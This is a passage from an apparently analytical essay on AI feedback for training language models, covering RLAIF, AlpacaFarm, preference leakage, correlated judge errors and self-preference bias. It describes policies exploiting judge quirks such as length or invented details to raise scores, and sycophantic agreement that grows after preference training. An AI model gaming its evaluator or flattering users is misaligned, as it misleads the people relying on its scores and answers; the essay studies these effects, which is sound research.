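The small feedback model is also relevant to the criticism that RLAIF works mainly because a strong model teaches a weak one. PaLM 2 Extra-Small was the same size as the policy it trained, and the policy still beat the baseline. The two models differed in training, since the feedback model had general instruction tuning and the policy had learned from Reddit summaries. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also reports that AI feedback can beat the baseline even when the feedback model is "the exact same checkpoint as the initial policy".

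Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF, which leaves out the reward model. Instead, the feedback model scores each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The researchers average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. With the small feedback model, direct RLAIF beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time and ordinary same-size RLAIF 60% of the time. After adjusting for length, these rates were 65% and 56%. On helpful dialogue it beat the baseline 66% of the time, according to the slides for *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. One likely advantage is that the feedback model scores the policy's current responses, whereas a reward model is trained on a fixed set of older ones.

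So RLAIF can produce some improvement without a stronger feedback model. These experiments don't test the other half of the criticism, that imitating a stronger model's answers may work better than RLAIF when such a model is available. Testing this would require a policy fine-tuned on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large.

### How human preferences could still have entered

A model described as "not previously trained with RL" may still have learned from human preferences through instruction tuning. Developers can select example answers that people liked, or have an RLHF-trained model write them, and then train the new model to imitate those answers. The finding also doesn't necessarily carry over to feedback models that have been through RLHF, such as the finished Claude models that Anthropic describes as ranking responses.

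The instructions could also have brought the model's judgments closer to people's. The detailed prompt for summaries defines coherence, accuracy and coverage in nearly the same words that OpenAI had given its human raters. These definitions probably made little difference to agreement, which was already 76.1% with a basic prompt that lacked them. Adding them raised agreement to 77.4%, and asking for reasoning as well raised it to 78.0%. Giving the model eight worked examples lowered it to 69.8%.

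Human feedback had also shaped some of the summaries the AI labeler was choosing between. By Stiennon and colleagues' breakdown, about 23% of the comparisons used to train their final reward models included at least one summary from a policy trained with RLHF. Both of Lee and colleagues' reward models learned from this kind of mixture, so the mixture can't explain a difference between them, but it may have helped make them similar.

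In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for the summary pairs. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for RLHF alone. People preferred the combined policy to RLHF alone 48% of the time, and neither difference was significant. Adding the AI labels should have improved the policy somewhat if they contained much information about quality that the human labels lacked. The result is consistent with a feedback model that mostly duplicates human judgments, wherever it learned them, though an experiment this size could easily miss a small benefit.

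Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, so they suggest that much larger amounts of AI feedback might help. Their results make this less promising. A reward model trained on AI labels came close to its final accuracy after about 5,000 comparisons, a twentieth of the dataset, while one trained on human labels kept improving slightly with more comparisons. One would expect this if AI labels have low noise and high bias.

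## AlpacaFarm and other studies in which similar models label and evaluate

In the Google comparison, people judged the finished policies, and the feedback models had not been through RLHF. Much of the open research on AI feedback has neither safeguard. Researchers have a commercial model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, label pairs of responses. Then the same model or a closely related one scores the trained policy. A high score may mean that the policy improved, or only that it learned to produce responses that this family of models rates highly.

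### Simulated crowdworkers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of human feedback so that academics could compare training methods without paying people for every label. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, on 10,000 example answers and had it write two outputs for each of another 10,000 instructions. The simulator and crowdworkers each labelled these pairs.

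The simulator was a pool of 13 annotators, each an OpenAI model with its own prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. The prompts differed in format and worked examples, and one instructed GPT-4 to prefer long outputs while another instructed it to prefer short ones. The researchers also flipped a random 25% of the choices in the training labels.

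The flips simulate the inconsistency of human labellers and don't favour either response. If the pool picks one response 90% of the time, flipping lowers that to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the response's lead in reward shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.85 but stays positive.

The researchers added the noise to reproduce over-optimisation. When a policy trains against a reward model fitted to human labels, people like its responses more at first and then less, as it starts to exploit errors in the reward model. The noisy pool showed the same rise and fall. When a single GPT-4 prompt did all the labelling and evaluating, the win rate kept rising. Dubois and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 is so consistent that a reward model can learn its preferences easily. Their experiments support this, since most of the effect came from the label noise. The choice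 of evaluator may also have contributed, because a policy that exploited a quirk of GPT-4's would have scored higher when GPT-4 was the evaluator.

### Agreement on individual pairs

Without the added noise, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs. Another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. These figures are low partly because one small model wrote both outputs in each pair and because some pairs differed only in punctuation.

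The crowdworkers chose the longer output 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. For outputs containing a list, the figures were 69% and 63%. Dubois and colleagues count this similarity in the simulator's favour, which is reasonable when the aim is to copy people, biases included. But it also means that a rule of always choosing the longer output would match a crowdworker about 62% of the time, not far below the pool's 65%. (The two figures may not use exactly the same labels, so this is a rough comparison.)

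The human labels weren't fully independent of GPT-4 either. From 34 crowdworkers, the researchers selected the 16 who agreed with them most. They then tracked each worker's agreement with GPT-4 and removed one who agreed only about half the time. That worker may well have been clicking at random, so the removal probably had little effect. A stricter filter would raise the agreement between people and AI simply by removing people who disagree with the AI.

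### Why a matching ranking is weaker evidence

AlpacaFarm ran training methods once with simulated labels and evaluators and once with human ones, and each time ranked the methods by how often their outputs beat Davinci003's. Its main result is that the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

That figure includes some easy cases, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. Without the models that the researchers hadn't trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94. The published win rates reproduce this figure with just six systems, two of which never used preference labels. These are the other four:

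| Method | Simulated labels and evaluators | Human labels and evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard RLHF algorithm) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 (write 1,024 responses, keep the one with the highest reward) | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tune on responses chosen that way) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tune on the preferred response in each pair) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

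The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The researchers left two other methods out of the human evaluation because those methods had done badly in development, so the human results can't show whether the simulator wrongly rejected a good method.

Comparing judges pair by pair gives far more than four data points. Each win rate here also averages over 805 instructions, so a judge can disagree with people on many of them and still rank the methods correctly. It only has to favour something that the better methods produce more of, such as length. With human labels, outputs averaged 683 characters for PPO after 40 training steps, 680 for best-of-128, at most 525 for expert iteration and 371 for binary FeedME. Someone who only counted characters would have put these methods in roughly the right order. (They would also have put the original LLaMA first,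 since it averages 951 characters, although people preferred it to Davinci003 only 6.5% of the time.)

A ranking also hides any bias that affects every method equally. If a judge gives ten extra points to every policy trained on its own labels, the order of those policies doesn't change.

Agreement on pairs doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people slightly more often than AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators did. Yet when that prompt was used for both labelling and evaluation, best-of-1024 ranked well ahead of PPO, the reverse of the human result. The ranking is the right thing to check when choosing between training methods, which was AlpacaFarm's purpose, but it is much less informative about whether the judge's choices reflect what people want.

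### A ten-point gain that people did not see

The researchers also had crowdworkers evaluate policies trained on simulated labels.

| Win rate over Davinci003 | Simulated evaluators | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy pool's labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on one GPT-4 prompt's labels | – | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | – | 55% |

PPO on simulated labels improved the model by 10 points according to the simulated evaluators, but not at all according to people. With 805 comparisons per policy, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so people's judgments would very likely have shown a 10-point gain.

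Label noise can't explain this gap by itself. Noise makes the reward model worse, and therefore the policy, but every evaluator should then rate the policy lower. If both figures describe the same policy, as they seem to, the policy must have learned something that the 13 annotators like and people don't. One published example suggests this could be long answers with invented details. Asked who made Berlin, the policy gives a history in which tribes arrive around 2300 BC and the Romans rename the city "Berlinium". However, the policy trained on human labels also makes things up, calling Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor.

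Training on GPT-4's labels without the flips produced a 6-point improvement in human evaluation, compared with 11 points for human labels. So a feedback model that has been through RLHF can supply preferences that are useful by human standards. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4 because the same small group of crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the policy trained on human labels had learned its own evaluators' preferences.

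### Imitating a stronger model

At the time, open RLAIF recipes often took their example answers from GPT-3.5 and their preferences from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that much of the benefit came from the switch to the stronger model. They distinguished a teacher model that writes example answers, a critic that supplies preferences and an evaluator that scores the result.

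The prompts were the first turns of about 46,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In the RLAIF runs, a base model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90% through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For most base models, this produced a win rate more than 10 points higher than imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts.

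But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial example answers, its feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

One likely reason is that preference training can only raise the probability of responses the policy already gives. Suppose an excellent response starts with a probability of one in a million and has a reward 0.5 higher than a typical one. With τ at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the response's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which still leaves it very rare. Sharma and colleagues simulated a similar case with 100 possible responses. The student's responses clustered around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Feedback improved the student but left it well below the level it reached by imitating the teacher.

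How the pairs were built may also matter. Each pair contained one answer from a teacher model and one from the fine-tuned policy, because this worked better than pairing two answers from the policy. When GPT-4 is both teacher and critic, the labels probably mostly reflect its preference for its own answers over a weaker model's, so they teach the policy little that it wouldn't learn by imitating GPT-4's answers.

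Sharma and colleagues caution against extending the result to human feedback. People may not be willing or able to write the detailed answers they would choose in a comparison, so imitating people often works less well than imitating GPT-4.

### Improvement or imitation?

All of these win rates come from AlpacaEval, a test scored by a model. Sharma and colleagues always used the same model and prompt for the evaluator and the critic, so that a mismatch between the two could not put RLAIF at a disadvantage. This makes RLAIF's failure to beat imitation more striking.

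But imitation also had an advantage, because GPT-4 was grading a policy trained on GPT-4's own answers. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, both approaches benefit, and imitation may benefit more. The experiment shows which approach GPT-4 scores higher, but people might rank them differently.

Some of the gain is probably still real. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's outputs to Davinci003's 70% of the time, so a policy that writes more like GPT-4 should usually be better by human standards. The simulated evaluators preferred GPT-4's outputs 79% of the time, which could reflect a bias towards their own outputs or a better ability to judge accuracy. Imitation and improvement can happen together, and we can't tell from a related model's score how much there is of each.

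A policy can also pick up preferences unrelated to quality. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-4o as the only judge for its preference data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) looked at cases where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tülu's base model favoured. DPO moved Tülu's choice towards GPT-4o's by 8 points, although the training pairs hardly ever mention brands. The 90% interval is wide, from 2 to 14 points, and the researchers had to query a newer GPT-4o than the one that did the labelling. If the effect is real, GPT-4o would be poor at detecting it as an evaluator, because it prefers the same brands.

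A judge doesn't always inflate a related model's score. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, beyond any similar excess among six control judges. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points and an old version of GPT-4 by 11.0, but GPT-4o-mini marked the same version of GPT-4 down by 7.0. Both the size and the direction of the bias therefore have to be measured, as in the controlled experiments on preference leakage.

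The format of the question can also tie labelling to evaluation. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that, for both people and models, scores given to two responses disagreed with a direct choice between them in 60% of comparisons. The feedback format strongly affected how the trained models did in evaluation. Using the same prompt to label and evaluate, as Sharma and colleagues did, could therefore help a policy in evaluation even if the labeller and evaluator share no bias about content.

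### Model-scored leaderboards and the correction for length

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for AlpacaFarm and became a public leaderboard. By 2024, it used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Asking a model for more detail could raise its score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when told to be detailed and 22.9% when told to be concise.

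Their correction fits a formula to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(model + length + instruction).

The first term measures how much better the model does than the baseline overall. The second depends on the difference in length and levels off when the difference is large. The third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths. After this correction, the detailed version scored 51.6% and the concise version 41.9%.

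The correction also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covers 38 models, and the evidence of improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with these models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

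A correction like this removes only the biases that someone thought to include. If GPT-4 Turbo favors a style that a model uses in every answer, the formula counts the effect in the model term, as if it were quality. The correlation with Chatbot Arena can't rule this out, for the same reasons that AlpacaFarm's matching ranking couldn't.

Length correction is still in use, often with a second judge. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) evaluates a policy built on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 and checks the result with a Qwen3.5 model. The second judge is unrelated to the first but comes from the same model family as the policy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has four model judges and three human annotators compare 150 pairs and reports each group's majority verdict separately. This is a better check, though a small one.

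Some researchers deliberately use one model's judgments for both training and evaluation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as correct by definition in both. This allows a controlled comparison of different kinds of judge, but the scores measure only agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

### Olmo 3, a recent open recipe

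Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the roughly 260,000 pairs in its preference data:

- In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. No judge compared them, and the recipe assumes that the larger model's response is better.
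- A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.
- The remaining 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

The main evaluation for general chat is AlpacaEval with the length correction and GPT-4.1 as judge. Most of the other tests in the main results have answer keys or automatic checks, and the main results include no human ratings.

The 32B chat model's AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 after preference training. That gain is hard to interpret alone, because GPT models supplied many of the preferences and all of the grades. But the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with fixed answers, also rose, from 12.7 to 35.2. That score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, so the training did improve the model in some respects. It is less clear how much of the improvement in chat people would notice. A final stage of reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable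 answers, raised the AIME score further to 67.8 but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 59.8.

Olmo 3 also limits how far Sharma and colleagues' conclusion extends. In one experiment, a 7B reasoning model already trained on example answers averaged 70.3 on a set of tests, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Further training to imitate Qwen3-32B's chosen responses lowered its average to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with the weaker model's, instead raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation didn't help because the chosen responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. Imitation may work best when the teacher's responses are much better than those earlier examples, as GPT-4's were in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

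Preference data can contain unwanted preferences even when no model has judged it. Sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with whatever the user believes, more than doubled in the 7B version of Olmo 3 after preference training. Training only on the Qwen pairs, which no model had judged, produced more of it than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

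## Preference leakage: higher scores for models trained on a related model's data

One way to check whether a judge model favours answers like its own is to compare its scores with those of a judge from another model family. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of the same model on answers from different developers' models, then had each developer's model grade the copies. The judges tended to favour the copy trained on their own answers.

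In the experiment, a generator model writes example answers, a student model learns to imitate them, and a judge model compares the student with other models. Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student higher than an equally capable unrelated judge would. The judge and generator are related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

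In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained the student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on these answers. They started from the base models because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's answers. The judges compared the trained students two at a time on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and on AlpacaEval 2.0.

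### The leakage score

Write WR(i, j) for the win rate of the student trained on model i's answers when model j is the judge. The average over the two judges is

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2,

and the leakage score is

½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }.

For the Mistral students on AlpacaEval, the win rates were:

| Judge | Student trained on GPT-4o's answers | Student trained on Gemini's answers |
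|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The first student averages 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, higher. The second student averages 54.05%, and Gemini's figure is 9.15 points, or 16.9%, higher. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

The two judges also differ by 18.3 points on the first student's win rate, which is nearly the same as the score. Without ties, the score simplifies to d / [4a(1 − a)], where d is that difference and a is the student's average win rate. When a is near one half, the denominator is near 1, so a score of 18% means that the judges are about 18 points apart, not that each adds 18% to its own student's win rate.

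The score compares two judges, so anything both reward (Q and c) cancels out, and only their individual preferences (b) remain. The score also doesn't show which judge's ratings are skewed.

### Which judges, students and data produce leakage

Averaged over the two tests, the scores were as follows. The comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from an additional experiment.

| Models used as generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
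|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The scores near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both judge these students fairly, or that both rate the same habits highly, in which case the bias cancels.

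To vary the relationship between generator and judge, Li and colleagues used the Mistral students from the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers (same prompts reused) | 19.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
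| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows add an intermediate model. One Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second Mistral model was trained on the first one's answers. The judge favoured the second model nearly as much as a model trained directly on the judge's answers. Habits can therefore pass through an intermediate model with little loss, and a developer who trains on public synthetic data may not know which models' habits the data contains.

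The drop from same-series to different-series judges within a family is harder to interpret. The same-series judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the different-series judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are also weaker models. A less consistent judge shows any preference less strongly, so relatedness may not account for the whole drop.

Smaller students generally had higher scores, though the trend was mild. In the Llama 3 family the score fell from 26.8% at 1B parameters to 23.4% at 8B, and in Qwen 3 from 31.8% at 0.6B to 25.6% at 14B. In Qwen 2.5 the score was highest at 3B, at 35.4%. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as format.

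They also mixed the generator's answers with human-written ones or with answers from other models, so that the generator's answers made up between 10% and 70% of the training data. The score rose with that share, and they found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

The habits seem to be partly stylistic. When a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The judges don't seem to need to identify their own students' answers to favor them. They did no better than guessing when asked to pick those answers out, whereas a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time.

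### Checks against human judgment

The leakage score uses no human labels, so a judge may favour its own student because that student's answers are better. Li and colleagues therefore had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority choice. Measured against those choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. This fits the leakage scores above, the largest of which involve Gemini. But with 100 questions, the margin of error on a single win rate is about 10 points, so the sample can only show large biases.

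The paper also compares rankings of three Vicuna models, which are open models trained on GPT outputs. On average, they ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. This is weak evidence, since a difference of about one place across three models could easily be chance.

A further check used pairs of responses that people had already labelled. Among the pairs where people preferred the other response, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly chose the target model's response, then subtracted the rate of the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 when the judge was told to be impartial, and 7.3 when the researchers estimated the bias from similar labelled examples and corrected for it. The paper describes the pairs inconsistently. In the main text, one response comes from a student of GPT-4, but in an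 appendix, GPT-4 competes against its student. If the appendix is correct, the test would measure GPT-4's preference for its own answers rather than leakage.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues found no such bias in a small study from October 2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They used answers written by Claude to train two small models to coach dental hygiene students. None of the five judges met the criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. However, both models learned from Claude, so the study could not compare models trained on data from different sources, as Li and colleagues did. No dental expert graded the answers either.

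### From imitation to preference labels

Preference leakage is more relevant to the RLAIF question than a judge's rating of its own text, because the student is a separate model, with its own pretraining, that has picked up the judge's habits through training. A policy trained on AI feedback may also have picked up its judge's habits this way.

But it would have acquired those habits differently. In most of these experiments, the student is trained to copy whole answers, so every example contains the generator's wording, layout and tone. A preference label only marks which of two responses is preferred, and in RLAIF the policy has often written both. The results apply to RLAIF only if labels transmit the same habits.

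In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested for preference leakage in students trained on a judge's choices. They trained Mistral on human-written examples, then had it write two responses per prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each chose between the responses, and the researchers used DPO to train one student on each judge's choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained by imitation.

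The 5.2% is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. If the two judges disagree on 30% of the questions, the standard error is about 2.4 points on Arena-Hard's 500 questions and 1.9 points on AlpacaEval's 805, so the Arena-Hard figure probably reflects a real effect and the true effect on AlpacaEval may be zero. The Arena-Hard result is still somewhat uncertain, because rewording the judges' prompt raised the score for imitation on that benchmark from 28.7% to 38.7%.

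Preference labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's individual taste than example answers do. That is reassuring about b, but the test reveals little about c, because GPT-4o and Gemini probably labelled most of the pairs the same way, so the two students had largely the same training. A bias that both judges share would leave the score at zero, even if it were as large as the ten-point gain in AlpacaFarm that appeared only with simulated evaluators.

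Other experiments show that a judge's choices can carry preferences unrelated to the quality of the responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used copies of the same model as judge and student. They gave the judge an arbitrary preference and had it label text on an unrelated subject. Training on those labels moved the student towards the same preference, though the effect was clearer for some preferences than for others. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge score the student's responses during reinforcement learning and found small effects in 17 of 48 settings. They detected none when the judge came from a different model family. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found transfer to unrelated models through DPO, but with preference pairs that researchers had selected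 to carry the trait.

These cases are artificial because the text gave the student no visible sign of the preference. A preference for long or reassuring answers is visible in the responses, so ordinary preference training can pass it on much more easily, and to any model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which students trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary labelling tasks took on some of the teacher's values. This happened with every dataset and student model tested.

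### Models that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to use an evaluator from another developer, though two models with no known connection may still be similar. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses separate judges for labelling and evaluation, but acknowledges that "leakage-free" describes the experimental framework and not the models' pretraining data.

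Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are by their answers to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with ten options. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 0.2² / 9, or 0.4%, of the time, so chance agreement is 64.4%. If their observed agreement is 75%, their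 similarity is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.30, compared with 0 for independent models.

Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. More accurate models also tend to score higher, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen 2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

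Some of the increase in scores can occur without favouritism, because a judge that treats a wrong answer as correct will accept it from any model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. If a feedback model and an evaluator make the same error, the policy can learn it in training and the evaluator will not penalise it.

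Similarity also increased with capability. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger collection, even after accounting for the models' developers. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Both studies are correlational and rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, where style doesn't matter.

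### How many opinions a panel contains

Recent work extends this to preferences. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with reference labels. The judges matched the labels about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

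n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which here is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Across the six leading models they tested, the errors of two judges from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of two Gemini models (0.40).

Mistakes in the labels could produce much of this correlation. Suppose 5% of the reference labels are wrong, and each judge makes real errors independently on 3% of the pairs. Each judge then disagrees with the label 7.7% of the time, mostly on the same mislabelled pairs, and their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.59. Judges whose real errors are independent would therefore look much like the three in the study. When Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random, the correlation barely changed. But they used weaker judges, which were wrong on over a third of the pairs, so a few extra bad labels made little difference.

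Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The same assumption predicts a correlation of about 0.02 between two judges that are right 66% of the time, but five open-weight judges with that accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better labels. A hundred people had judged each item, mostly by deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Nine models from seven families provided as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, depending on the dataset. For people, the figure was 4.0 to 5.8. On the main dataset, all nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce less than one such item. In about half of these cases, the models labeled the item a contradiction where most people did not, which looks like a shared bias toward that label.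 Going from five judges to nine added only about 0.2 of an independent vote.

Apparent shared errors are harder to interpret when the labels are preferences. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, Hossain and colleagues' three judges matched the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The judges may have a common bias, or they may be detecting harms that the labellers missed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across vendors. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data can't distinguish between them.

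Competing companies' models may end up alike for several reasons. The models learn from much of the same web text, and their human labellers may follow similar instructions. Companies may also train their models on other models' outputs. Kuai and colleagues name this as a primary source of hidden dependence, and the Mistral experiment with an intermediate model suggests that habits could survive the transfer.

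How much preference training contributes is still unclear. Goel and colleagues found that models become more similar as they become more capable, and that this trend is stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training makes models more alike. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges with reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But that training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, far less than a commercial model receives.

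## Measuring whether judges favour their own answers

Preference leakage concerns a judge scoring another model that learned from it. A judge may also score its own answers, as in RLAIF when the feedback model and the policy start out as the same model. Early studies found that judges favour their own answers, but later studies with better controls found that most of this effect disappeared.

### Recognition or predictability

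In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to choose between their own summaries of news articles and other summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, they reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different explanation the same year, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the judge predicts well. A model generates words to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it, and it could favour them without recognising them. This explanation fits better with Li and colleagues' finding that judges favoured their own students' answers without being able to identify them.

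Choosing between the explanations requires knowing how large the preference is. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure this, because a model that writes better answers than its opponent should usually pick its own.

### Subtracting a panel's verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for quality with a panel of three other models. They write judge A's score for a response as Q(r) + b(r), the three-part sum from before without the shared term c. Let δ be how much better A's own response is than the other one, and b how much extra A gives its own. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A picks its own response with probability σ(δ + b), and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference between the two over all prompts:

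DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

When b is zero, the score is zero, however good A's responses are. When b is small, the score is roughly b times the slope of σ at δ. The slope is 0.25 when two responses are equally good and about 0.05 when one is better by 3. A bias of 0.4 therefore adds about 10 points to a judge's win rate against an equally good model, but 1.5 points against a much weaker one. So DBG scores are comparable between judges only if the quality gap between judge and opponent is about the same for each.

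Nobody can observe σ(δ), so the researchers estimated it from the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested judges from other families, namely Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the response with the higher average probability won.

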